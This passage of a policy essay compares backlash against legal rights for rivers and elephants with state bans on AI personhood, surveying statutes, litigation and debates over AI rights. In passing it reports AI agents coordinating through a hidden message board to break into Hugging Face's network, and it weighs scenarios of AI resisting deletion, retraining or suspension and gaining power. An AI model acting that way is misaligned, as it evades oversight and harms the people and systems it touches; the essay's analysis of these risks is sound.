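Idaho and Utah, which forbid personhood for AI, also treat embryos as human beings in their criminal law. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing a human embryo or fetus. Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child "at any stage of its development", although the state allows abortion up to 18 weeks.

For *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Sital Kalantry asked the sponsors of both bans on AI personhood for their reasons. Tammy Nichols of Idaho replied that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". Walt Brooks of Utah expected AI to develop human-like features but said that "basic principles suggest they are not people". Asked about embryos, he said that "pre-birth entities are persons".

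Kalantry concludes that the two legislators use human genes as the test for personhood. An embryo passes, while AI systems, rivers and elephants fail. Companies also fail, yet both states recognise them as persons, which Kalantry considers incoherent. The legislators could reasonably reply, using Kurki's distinction between intrinsic and instrumental reasons for personhood, that embryos deserve the status and companies have it because it is useful. But this does not explain why an AI system could not also be a person for practical reasons, which Utah's statute rules out as well.

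Some people argue that embryos are persons because they have the potential to become people, and Kalantry suggests that the same reasoning would cover AI, which may one day resemble humans. The comparison seems weak because an embryo that survives becomes one particular person, whereas today's chatbot would not itself become a conscious successor.

Kalantry does not want AI systems to be persons either. She relies on the legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory, under which a nonhuman entity qualifies if it has morally relevant interests, such as avoiding suffering, or if its personhood would benefit people. Kalantry thinks current AI meets neither condition but accepts that this could change.

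Two states are little evidence of a general link, and conservative majorities might have passed both kinds of law for separate reasons. Tennessee's bill did combine the subjects at first, but it would probably have lost most of its Democratic votes if senators had kept the embryo language. Linking the subjects may motivate conservatives, but it makes a broad coalition against AI personhood harder to build.

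In *About the Book*, Boyle links AI to earlier "personhood wars" over companies, animals and when life begins. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, describes arguments for AI rights as following the same track as those for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees.

### The left's suspicion of corporate personhood

The drafters of Tamaqua's ordinance treated rights for ecosystems and limits on corporations as parts of one fight. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) starts from the same hostility to corporate personhood, which it says the rich have used to gain privileges and escape accountability. But it opposes rights for robots, concluding that technology investors now want to extend the same legal fiction to them. The same suspicion of corporations leads to opposite conclusions about rights because companies pollute rivers but make AI systems.

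Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, has argued against robot rights with Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, and more recently with Mor Naaman, an information scientist. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that no experiment can settle whether a machine is conscious, because someone must still decide what the result means. They see the debate as a proxy for a dispute about legal protection, because if a system can suffer, mistreating it looks like a crime and turning it off may look like killing. They therefore want society to refuse to treat AI as conscious, as a deliberate choice to protect human rights.

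Their best example is speech. A language model can write almost unlimited text, so if the law protected its expression, its operators could flood public consultations and legislators' inboxes. Some conservatives compared rights for rivers to inflation. That comparison seemed wrong for most rights, but it works better for speech, because each person's chance of being heard shrinks as machine-written messages multiply.

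But a legislature could protect AI systems from cruelty without giving them a right to speak, as laws already do for animals. Naaman and Pasquale are right that consciousness may never be proved, but lawmakers often act on uncertain evidence about minds, including those of animals. Refusing protection regardless of the evidence would be a serious mistake if some future system did suffer.

These critics and the religious conservatives want nearly the same law for different reasons. Naaman and Pasquale reject AI consciousness because AI is "made, not born", a phrase that a conservative could also use. This agreement may help explain why Democrats in Tennessee and Oklahoma voted for bills whose sponsors spoke of the Creator.

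### AI-risk advocates

A newer group of opponents objects to AI rights out of fear that AI might seize power, which was not a concern for opponents of rights for Lake Erie. This group includes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The institute titled its December podcast with Aguirre *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*.

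Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, separate the "natural" personhood of human beings from the "juristic" personhood of companies. This closely matches Kurki's division between intrinsic and instrumental reasons, and the distinction is old. Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 is traditionally credited with the idea that a monastery could be a fictional person, with rights of a different kind from those of a human being with a soul.

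On the natural route, Hoel and Aguirre require a unified, lasting consciousness in which things can feel good or bad. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious, given their architecture, and think any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind, partly because frontier systems increasingly operate as swarms. Ehrett adds that a chatbot is only an interface to a model running across many data centres, so it is unclear whether the chatbot or the model would be the person. A river is easier to identify. But the lack of a stable identity is a better reason to deny a system votes or property than to ignore its pain.

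On the juristic route, they predict a slippery slope. Limited rights would help AI systems to gain further ones, until humans lost power to a "rights monster". Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, gives several reasons:

- AI systems are easier to see as human than companies are, and they can argue for their own rights.
- Rights are by nature freedom from someone else's control.
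- AI systems can be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.
- Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI system that ran one could use them all.

The last of these is the most immediate, because Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely. The rights would legally belong to the company, as they do when a human manages it, but with no human in charge, the difference between the company's rights and the AI's would matter little in practice.

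The voting example is weaker. Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote, so juristic personhood does not automatically lead to voting rights. The river cases are also some evidence against a slippery slope. The Whanganui River's powers have not grown since 2017, and its guardians still cannot veto a water permit. But the prediction depends on AI systems being able to lobby, which a river cannot do. AI systems could also lobby without any rights, so a ban on personhood would address only part of this danger.

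Hoel and Aguirre want human control of every AI system, a register of systems, and decisions that people can read in court, so that no one can use AI to avoid liability. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel (2026), in *Introducing*, compares this to a surface that repels water. On this view, engineers do not need to solve the problem of consciousness if they can stay well away from anything that might produce it.

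This approach is more careful than a non-sentience clause, which doesn't change how the machines are designed. Hoel aims for a system that no current or future theory of consciousness would count as conscious. That is hard to guarantee, since nobody knows what future theories will require, but even partial success would make it easier to justify denying these systems rights.

### Who is on the other side?

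The river campaigns had the support of petitioners, tribes and national advocacy groups. The possible allies for AI are a few organisations, such as the AI Rights Institute, and a larger number of academics, many of whom do not favour granting AI personhood now.

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who study the welfare of AI systems, are the nearest equivalent to animal advocates, although they ask for much less than the Nonhuman Rights Project did for its elephants. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, goes further towards legal rights. In the *Yale Law Journal Forum* she describes personhood as "a mutable characteristic" and asks what a court should do if an AI system persuades the judge that it can think and is unhappy. She also warns that AI may become more powerful than people and treat them as they treated it. Ehrett replies that this would be a reason to stop building such systems. That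 is a fair answer, but it assumes that someone can stop their development.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the same premise as Hoel and Aguirre but reaches the opposite conclusion. Salib and Goldstein expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people do not want, which would make the two sides rivals and could lead to catastrophic violence. They think existing law makes this worse because a system that can't own anything or enforce a promise gains little by cooperating. In a 2025 AXRP interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib argues that AI systems would be less likely to attack humanity if they had rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. New Zealand's settlements were also bargains, but the Crown made them with iwi, whereas Salib and Goldstein would have people bargain with the AI systems themselves.

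The two pairs disagree mainly about whether people can keep control of very capable systems. If people can, giving these systems the right to own property and make contracts gives up some of that control for little benefit. If they can't, a system with something to lose may be safer than one with nothing to lose. Neither side has much evidence about how such a system would behave, and wrongly granted rights would be hard to take back, which favours caution about granting them early.

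The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and others worry that giving AI systems rights would outlaw an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow one even if an AI system were a natural person with a right to continued existence. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety. An operator could suspend a dangerous system while saving its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its current state, subject to regular review. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The argument seems sound as legal principle. In practice, a system dangerous enough to need suspending might also be good at fighting the suspension in court, and safety could depend on how quickly a judge acted.

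Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Some steps against one danger can increase the other. The river and lake disputes had no equivalent, because protecting a lake's interests could cost a farmer money but did not make the lake more dangerous.

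### Why AI companies differ from farms

Drewes Farms could only lose from the Lake Erie amendment, whereas personhood for an AI system could both help and hurt the company that made it.

AI personhood would help companies by shielding them from liability, which is what Froomkin and Kalantry fear. Kalantry adds that an AI agent might have too little money to pay its victims, and that courts rarely let victims of an ordinary company collect from its owners. California has already removed part of this protection, without mentioning personhood, by barring defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

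The company could also lose control of its product under the same status. An agent with property rights might keep its earnings, and one with a right to continued existence might resist deletion or retraining. An outsider might ask a court for permission to represent the agent. The company would do best under a status that made its systems liable for debts but gave them no protection, which corresponds to the active incidents in Kurki's bundle without the passive ones.

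Ehrett suspects that companies could benefit even from protective rights. AI systems depend on their makers' hardware, so the makers would be their natural representatives and could present their own interests as those of a vulnerable client. An AI company would then be both the guardian and the party most likely to cause harm, whereas a river's guardian is usually not the polluter. The zoos in the elephant cases were in a similar position, but they had no liability to pass to the elephants.

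Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take a more flexible approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and assign to solve particular problems. Their approach closely resembles Kurki's theory, and would allow either a well-designed liability scheme or one that suited developers, depending on who wrote the scheme.

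Companies can also get some of the benefits of rights without making a machine a person. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) collects examples from recent lawsuits. Character.AI, sued by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself, argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. It also argued that the chatbot was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI also invoked free speech when the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued over his suicide. It also argued that it offered ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got around its safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI told a court in Colorado that the output of its chatbot, Grok, is protected speech.

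Stanger and Schneier object that companies call AI output their own speech when a state regulates it but blame the machine when the output causes harm. In these cases the companies claimed the rights for themselves or their users. A statute saying that AI is not a person would not affect those claims, so companies may care much less about nonpersonhood than about the liability rules attached to it in Ohio and Missouri.

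### Anthropic and Microsoft's AI chief

The sharpest public disagreement over moral status within the AI industry is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes Claude's intended values, Anthropic says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being with moral status. After retiring Claude Opus 3, the company interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog.

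In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a ban on abusive behaviour towards its models, in force from 12 November. The ban covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). It applies only in extreme cases and excludes ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing.

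In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) states that AI systems are not conscious and should stay that way. He makes three objections to Anthropic's approach. First, the company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and people then take Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a sign that it might have an inner life. Second, encouraging human-like qualities strengthens the illusion of an inner life. Third, consciousness probably requires a living body that must work to stay alive.

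The objection about training is a good one, but it also applies to a model trained to deny having feelings, so that model's denials would not be evidence either. The biological argument is reasonable, though the science is unsettled, as Suleyman partly concedes. In a later post, reported by Landymore (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, he said that he would change his mind if evidence emerged, and that if conscious AI is possible, building it would be "reckless".

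Suleyman's larger concern is control. He cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, told to maximise their score on a test, coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asks how much worse it would have been if they had also believed that people were violating their rights. The worry is reasonable, although by his own account the agents escaped without any such belief.

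The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Anthropic has not said that Claude is conscious, and its rule against abuse is a condition of using a product, not a claim that Claude is a legal person. Both companies sell AI models, so commercial interest alone cannot explain why they differ. Outside critics have been harsher. The conservative Patriot Post's *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* (2026) called the policy part of a campaign to make people treat AI as conscious and an attack on human dignity. But Musk defended Anthropic's stance, writing that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Naaman and Pasquale see such concern for AI as a calculated way for powerful people to create AI, protect it and blame it for their own misconduct. The liability risk is real, but a rule against abusing a chatbot does not shift blame to it.

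### Public opinion

In a representative survey published by the Sentience Institute in 2023, most Americans did not think existing AI systems were sentient, according to *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*. The essay predicts a long period of disagreement, not a sudden change of view. People differ widely in how much moral consideration they give AI, and they are more willing to give it to systems that look human or seem to have experiences.

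The survey predates the lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers' suicides, as well as all of the AI-only bills, so it is a poor guide to current opinion. Naaman and Pasquale say that people, especially heavy users, increasingly see AI as conscious. Ehrett cites figures that a quarter of young American adults think AI could replace real romantic relationships and a tenth are open to an AI friendship. These figures concern attachment, and someone can be fond of a chatbot without wanting it to own property.

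The wording of a poll question could matter as much as its timing. The Utah survey found majority support for the Great Salt Lake's rights with a question that mentioned water but not personhood. A poll about cruelty to a conscious machine would probably find much more sympathy than one about legal personhood for chatbots. Lopsided votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma suggest that legislators there see little public demand for chatbot personhood.

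Voters in Toledo, Everett and Orange County had a practical reason to approve rights for nature, because they wanted clean water. Few people would gain anything comparable from rights for an AI system. The likeliest exceptions are users who rely on a chatbot for company or emotional support. Kalantry acknowledges that they have an interest in its continued existence. If a company shut down a chatbot that many people depended on, those users would have a grievance of their own, as Toledo's residents did. Some might ask for the chatbot to have rights, although a rule requiring notice or continued access would meet most of their needs.

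## Which legal tactics carry over to disputes about AI?

Opponents of legal status for AI can reuse almost every tactic that worked against legal rights for rivers and elephants, but fewer of the supporters' tactics carry over. Most American rights-of-nature laws are local ordinances, which hardly suit AI systems because they have no watershed or town of their own. Lawsuits in an AI system's name are possible but will often be unnecessary, because its developer or user can sue in their own name. The most useful tool for supporters is an ordinary company run by an AI system, a tool river campaigners had little use for.

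### Ordinances, plaintiffs and early challenges

Voters in Toledo, Everett and Orange County passed laws about water that they drank or lived beside. But one AI model may run in data centres in several states and answer users in all of them, so a city that gave it rights would be trying to control conduct far outside its limits, as Toledo did with farms. Utah's ban also stops city and county councils from granting personhood to AI.

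A city has more freedom with the AI systems it uses itself. It could tell its staff to save a chatbot's weights when they retire it, without making the chatbot a legal person. Local laws would do little for opponents of AI status either, because a city's declaration would not bind state judges. But a city can regulate local businesses, as Houston did when it banned robot brothels.

Unlike a river or an elephant, an AI system could write its own complaint. A judge would still have to decide whether the system can be a party, and who may speak for it if the company running it objects. An order to pay or preserve the system would have to specify which of thousands of running copies it covered, whereas a zoo could easily have carried out an order to move Happy the elephant.

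Evidence that an AI system is intelligent would probably not help in court. *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding "Personhood" for Nonhuman Intelligences*, an online forum discussion, draws on a survey of American decisions about artificial entities. In those cases, judges rarely considered an entity's autonomy and never considered its intelligence.

Someone else can often bring the case anyway. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which Liebman mentions, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler sued over a picture that his AI system had generated. A federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that an AI system is not an "author" under the Copyright Act, but the courts could interpret the statute without the system as a plaintiff. Companies can also claim rights over what their systems produce, as Character.AI did with its free-speech defence. Ehrett thinks that treating AI output as the company's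 speech is perhaps the most straightforward path to "de facto AI personhood".

Neither route helps if the complaint is that the developer is mistreating the system. There may be no other injured party, and the developer will not sue itself. This situation most resembles Happy's, and it is the one where a suit in the AI system's own name would matter.

Lawsuits filed before a law is enforced favour opponents of AI status. An Ohio farm could challenge the Lake Erie amendment straight away because the amendment exposed the farm to fines and lawsuits. If a state let any resident sue on behalf of AI systems, an AI company could probably challenge the law just as quickly. A ban on personhood exposes nobody to a penalty, so it is hard to find anyone with standing to challenge it, as the Nonhuman Rights Project discovered in Utah.

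### The challenge to Utah's ban

The Nonhuman Rights Project works for animals, but its 2025 lawsuit challenged all of Utah's nonpersonhood statute, so a win would also have ended the ban on AI personhood. The plaintiffs wanted courts to keep the power to decide whether any nonhuman has rights. They were not asking the judge to decide that question, as Davis explained in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*.

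The Nonhuman Rights Project's main argument was about the separation of powers. Utah's constitution forbids officials in one branch of government to exercise functions that belong to another, unless the constitution expressly allows it. In its complaint, the group followed the three steps Utah courts use to apply this rule. It argued that legislators exercise the powers of one branch, that they took over a core function of the courts by deciding who may hold common-law rights, and that nothing in the constitution expressly permits them to do so.

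The second step is the weak one. The Utah Attorney General's Office's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) relies on a 2019 case about public access to streams, in which Utah's supreme court said that legislators may "recalibrate and even reverse" its common-law decisions. If legislators can reverse a court's answer, it is hard to see why they cannot give their own answer first.

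The plaintiffs' best precedent was another 2019 decision, in which Utah's supreme court struck down a requirement that people with malpractice claims get a certificate from a state licensing agency before going to court. A widow had sued over her husband's death after an operation, but she had no certificate. The court ruled for her because the requirement let an agency dispose of a claim with no review by a judge. The plaintiffs argued that the legislature was disposing of personhood cases in the same way. But the agency had judged the merits of one widow's claim, whereas the personhood statute changes a general rule and leaves judges to apply it.

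The plaintiffs also invoked a clause that promises "every person" a remedy in court. The state's lawyers answered that the clause does not protect animals because they are not persons. An AI system would get the same reply, so the entities on Utah's list cannot easily use this clause to object to being on it.

Judge Robert Faust dismissed the case on 8 May 2025 without ruling on these arguments. The plaintiffs had claimed no injury of their own and relied on Utah's public-importance rule, which the state's supreme court had used in 2006 to let the Sierra Club challenge a coal-fired power plant. The state's lawyers replied that other people were better placed to sue. They also pointed out that legislators had just abolished the rule, effective 7 May. Liebman says only that the case was dismissed as non-justiciable, meaning that it was not a dispute for a court to decide, so it is unclear whether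 the new law was decisive.

No appeal seems to have followed. Neither Liebman's April 2026 article nor The Regulatory Review, which called the case pending that June, mentions one. Utah normally allows thirty days to appeal a final judgment, so the deadline has probably passed. The constitutional questions remain open for someone else to raise.

A new challenger would need an injury of their own. The Utah Attorney General's Office suggested that one might arise if a relative contested a will that left money to a pet. Either side might then have to argue about the statute, which would give a court a real dispute to settle. The case might also be moved to a new three-judge panel. According to the ACLU of Utah, a law signed in February 2026 lets the state request such a transfer in civil cases in which it is a party. Planned Parenthood has asked the state's supreme court to stop one in an abortion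 case.

### What can a legislature use?

State preemption would defeat local AI rights, as it defeated Orange County's charter amendment. But no American city seems to have granted AI any rights, so states have little to preempt.

A standing bar would be more useful to opponents. Ohio's clause does not cover AI because it excludes human creations, but a legislature could copy it and replace "nature" with "artificial intelligence". Nobody could then sue in an AI system's name. People could still sue the system if another law made it liable, so a legislature could make AI agents liable for harm without letting them use the courts. A bar would defeat Salib and Goldstein's proposal because AI systems could not enforce their contracts.

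A nonpersonhood statute also applies when the AI system is a defendant or an owner. It therefore blocks AI liability as well as AI rights, which makes it a less precise tool for legislators who mainly want to hold someone accountable.

Supporters of AI status can use legislation too. In 2017 the European Parliament considered a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they would be responsible for any damage they caused. According to Ehrett, technologists reacted strongly against the idea, and later resolutions have not revived it. The proposal concerned duties, and its opponents asked how a robot could ever be held responsible. Advocates who want protection for AI systems would have an even harder case to make.

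### An AI agent that runs a company

Suppose Dana, a translator, forms a limited liability company and puts an AI agent in charge of it. The agent finds customers, does the translations and pays for its own computing. The company's operating agreement, the contract that governs it, promises the agent 10 percent of the profits. In the first year the company makes a profit of $400,000. Dana then sells most of her share to an investor, who refuses to pay the $40,000 and plans to replace the agent. A nonprofit asks a court to recognise that the money belongs to the agent.

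In a state with no special statute, the judge would start from the ordinary rule that only a legal person can sue. The nonprofit's lawyer might reply that the state's code defines "person" broadly, with a phrase such as "other legal entity". Colorado's code has that phrase, but the elephants still lost their case. A judge would probably say that it covers only entities the law already recognises, and would dismiss the case. But a higher court could later rule differently, and could recognise the claim to $40,000 without deciding whether the agent may vote, marry or resist deletion.

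In a state with an Ohio-style bar that covered AI, the judge would dismiss the claim without reading the operating agreement. Dana, who still owns part of the company, could sue the investor in her own name for breaking the agreement. The bar would not affect her case, because it would be based on a contract she had signed.

The text in Blomquist and colleagues shows that Idaho's ban is in the "Parties to Actions" chapter of the state's code. A judge there would have to reject a suit in the agent's name. It is less clear whether the agent could hold a right to the money if Dana sued instead, because the statute does not define personhood. The nonprofit could argue that one contractual right does not make the agent a person. Liebman raises similar puzzles, such as whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to electricity but not a right to own property.

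Utah's statute is the least favorable to the agent. Its definition includes the rights of "a person other than an individual", such as a company, and companies own money and enforce contracts, so the judge would almost certainly refuse the agent's claim. On the broadest reading, under which any right makes its holder a person, Dana could not enforce the promise on the agent's behalf either. The statute would then have caused her a loss, which is the kind of injury the Nonhuman Rights Project lacked. A dispute like this could revive the constitutional challenge.

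The company keeps its own rights in all four states. It can own the $400,000, sign contracts, sue customers who do not pay and be sued over a bad translation, even if the agent makes every decision. Reyes (2021) calls this autonomous corporate personhood. Idaho's saving clause most likely protects Dana's company even if she formed it after 2022.

Dana could also have drafted the promise differently. The agreement could require the company to spend 10 percent of its profits on computing for the agent, without giving the agent any money. Dana could enforce that as a part-owner. Many states also allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person, with a human named to enforce them. Either arrangement would give the agent much of what the nonprofit wanted, and neither would require a judge to rule on the agent's status.

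The agent would still have no protection against the company's owners. Depending on the agreement, the investor could replace the agent, change the terms or close the company and keep the money. A founder could make this harder, for example by requiring a nonprofit's consent to any change, but people would have to enforce the requirement. The bills in Missouri and Ohio would also bar AI systems from holding office in a company.

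AI Frontiers suggests that companies like Dana's could help show whether legal penalties change an AI agent's behaviour. A court might fine the company for late work, and researchers could check whether the agent became more punctual. The experiment needs no new law, but its results would be hard to interpret as long as a human owner could also step in after a fine. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes the threat to the coherence of legal systems as a major and neglected risk of AI agents. Dana's company shows how this problem could arise, because its agent can commit the company to a contract but cannot hold the company to a promise.

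### Could federal law override the state bans?

Congress can preempt state laws much as states preempt city laws, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. It does not appear to have done so for AI as of early December 2026. Hayden records two failed attempts in 2025. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws collapsed in July, and in December supporters failed to get similar provisions into the annual defence bill.

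President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws later that month. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state statute. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework for Congress to enact, which would preempt state rules and which it described as "minimally burdensome" for AI companies. States have kept regulating. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, one of the laws the administration has criticised, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026).

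These proposals do not seem aimed at nonpersonhood statutes. The administration complains that fifty sets of rules burden AI companies, but the bans in Idaho and Utah bind public bodies and require nothing of companies, and Tennessee's law only defines a word. A sweeping federal ban on state AI laws might still reach these statutes, depending on its wording. Hayden thinks earlier attempts at such a ban were so broad that they would very likely have ended existing state rules on social media.

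The AI-only bills in Missouri and Ohio are more exposed to federal preemption because they also tell companies and users what to do. A broad federal law would displace rules like Missouri's duties to report deaths and serious injuries. It might leave the non-sentience clause alone, since that clause places no burden on companies. Missouri would then keep its declaration about consciousness but lose the rules meant to make someone responsible for harm. A narrower federal law might avoid this. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which she had not introduced by April 2026, would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

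Congress could also legislate on AI status. The federal code's general definition of "person" includes companies and partnerships and does not mention AI. Congress could exclude AI systems from that definition or let them sue under a particular federal law. If it let them sue, judges in Idaho and Utah would have to honour the federal right whatever their state statutes say. State law would still govern most contracts, property and marriages, so the state bans would keep much of their effect.

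### Expiry dates, review triggers and narrower bans

None of the state bans expires or requires anyone to look at new evidence. The Regulatory Review proposes a remedy for each problem. The first is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. Oklahoma's bill, for example, could have banned AI personhood for ten years. Congress uses sunset clauses for surveillance powers.

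A legislature can repeal a ban with or without a sunset clause, so the clause only changes what happens when legislators do nothing. Without one, a ban that few voters think about could stay in force for decades. Supporters of the bans would object that human dignity does not expire, and those who believe that only people bear God's image would see nothing to review. But they could vote for renewal, and would lose only if most legislators had come to disagree or could not agree on anything.

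Legislators could deadlock over renewing a ban on AI personhood. Several powers under the PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate failed to agree on renewing them. An accidental lapse of such a ban would do less harm, because courts would return to the ordinary rules, under which no AI system is a person, and legislators could pass the ban again. But ten years may be too long before a ban expires. Idaho's ban is older than ChatGPT, and a ten-year clause would have kept it in force until 2032.

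The second remedy is a review trigger. If a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had "materially changed", legislators would have to review the ban. That wording would cause arguments. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers reported emotion-like representations inside a model that affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Legislators could disagree about whether that is a material change. Somebody would also have to request the study from the Academies and pay for it, and one legislature cannot force a later one to take a review seriously.

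This kind of trigger suits non-sentience clauses better than bans on personhood, because a report on consciousness would not settle the practical case for personhood. On that case, AI Frontiers suggests that committees and universities study AI status now and try narrow versions of it on a small scale.

The Regulatory Review also cites Britain, which it says set up a standing committee on animal sentience "rather than legislating which species qualify". That is not quite accurate, because the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lists the animals it covers, which are vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives. A minister can add other invertebrates, and the committee reports on whether government policy has taken animals' welfare into account. The British model is still useful for AI because legislators decided which animals to cover now and left a simple way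 to add more.

AI Frontiers favors replacing broad bans with narrow ones, on AI systems voting, marrying, or accessing bank accounts and the stock market. The case for the voting ban is strongest, because AI systems are so easy to copy. That ban would also change almost nothing, because election laws already limit voting to human beings. AI Frontiers suggests that taking part in elections might teach AI agents civic norms, but that seems a weak reason to keep the option open.

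A ban on bank accounts would be harder to write. Banks and investment firms already use software to move money and trade shares, so a ban on any "access" by AI would restrict ordinary business. A ban only on accounts in an AI system's own name would avoid this but would not affect an agent like Dana's, which uses the company's account.

People who fear a gradual loss of control to AI, such as Hoel and Aguirre, would find narrow bans too weak because these bans do not stop AI systems from owning property or making contracts. Narrow bans also leave judges free to recognise AI systems as persons for any purpose that legislators did not list. A legislature could prevent this by barring its courts from recognising new kinds of legal person without a statute, and it could give that rule an expiry date.

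## How much can one backlash predict about another?

Disputes over rivers can help forecast the politics of AI status only if both develop for similar reasons. Political scientists have tested ideas about backlash mainly on gay rights, and they disagree about how often the public turns against a group that wins legal rights. Their evidence suggests that the river laws are a better guide to what organised opponents will do about AI than to what most people will think.

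### Reaction or precaution?

Liebman calls the Idaho and Utah statutes backlash and considers more of them "virtually inevitable". But Idaho's sponsor conceded that nobody in the state was seeking such rights. Legislators may be reacting to a claim that has succeeded or one that campaigners are still pursuing. They can also act before anyone in their state has made a claim.

| Measure | What had already happened in the state | What legislators were doing |
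|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2019 | Toledo's voters had approved rights for Lake Erie | Reacting to a success |
| Washington, 2025 (bill only) | Everett's voters had approved rights for a watershed | Reacting to a success |
| Florida, 2020 | An Orange County commission was looking into rights for two rivers | Reacting to an attempt |
| Utah, 2024 | Campaigners wanted legal status for the Great Salt Lake | Reacting to an attempt |
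| Idaho, 2022 | No campaign | Acting in advance |
| Tennessee, 2026 | No known claim on behalf of an AI system | Acting in advance |

Idaho's legislators were responding to events in other states. Toledo had voted to give Lake Erie legal rights three years earlier, and New York's highest court was considering the case of Happy the elephant while the legislators debated. But nobody was pressing a comparable claim for an AI system. Even in Utah, legislators included AI as a precaution in a law prompted by opposition to rights for nature.

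This limits what the votes on these laws can show. A ban on a status that nobody holds takes nothing away from anyone at the time, so legislators meet little resistance and can pass it without much conviction. A dispute over a status that somebody already has could be much harder.

The political scientist Vesla Weaver uses "frontlash" for a strategy in which people who have lost one political fight take up a related issue to regain control of the agenda, as *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) explains. The theory does not seem to fit Idaho, because the opponents of river rights had not lost: a judge had struck down Toledo's amendment two years before. It might apply to conservatives who lost over same-sex marriage and then turned to defining sex and personhood. Walt Brooks, Utah's sponsor, compared personhood to disputes over gender, but one legislator's remarks are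 weak evidence of a strategy.

### Can winning in court backfire?

The legal historian Michael Klarman argued in *Courts, Social Change, and Political Backlash* (2011) that rulings far ahead of public opinion can set back the cause they support, at least for a while. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. By that autumn, Americans' support for the death penalty exceeded opposition by 25 points, up from about 10, and 35 states passed new death penalty laws within four years. In 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage. The number of states with constitutional bans on it rose from three at the time to about thirty by 2011.

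Klarman gives several reasons why court rulings can provoke backlash. Judges often pass over a compromise that most people would accept, such as civil unions. A ruling makes front-page news when a gradual reform might not. A ruling also encourages the winning side to act on it, as San Francisco did when it began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, and this can anger opponents more than the ruling itself. Opponents may also care more about the issue than supporters do. In 2004, 34 percent of those against same-sex marriage said the issue would influence their choice of candidate, compared with 6 percent of those in favour.

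No American court has given rights to a river or an elephant, so the nature disputes include no ruling of the kind Klarman studied. Toledo's vote comes closest, because the amendment bypassed compromises, such as a precise limit on fertiliser, and set the city against the farms around it. Utah is a stranger case, because Brooks cited Happy's lawsuit, which had failed. Publicity from a lawsuit can apparently provoke legislators even when the claim fails, so there is reason to be cautious about bringing hopeless test cases on behalf of AI systems.

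Klarman's reasons are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. An unpopular ruling does not always cause a backlash. California's supreme court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage in 1948, decades before most Americans accepted such marriages. According to *Courts and the Politics of Backlash* (2009), the ruling made headlines around the world but drew almost no political reaction.

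Klarman made one testable forecast. In the Los Angeles Times' *A gay marriage backlash?* (2013), he wrote that a national ruling for same-sex marriage was unlikely to provoke a strong backlash. He reasoned that Republicans would not be united in condemning the ruling, since prominent members of the party had publicly supported same-sex marriage, and that officials would find it nearly impossible to evade. The Supreme Court issued such a ruling in 2015. A study that Bishin and colleagues cite found that it did not change opinions on same-sex marriage, but people came to see support for it as more normal.

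By the same reasoning, a ruling that gave an AI system rights might meet more resistance. Republican legislators have so far been nearly united against AI personhood, and a company could evade a ruling by altering or retiring the system.

### Keck's reply

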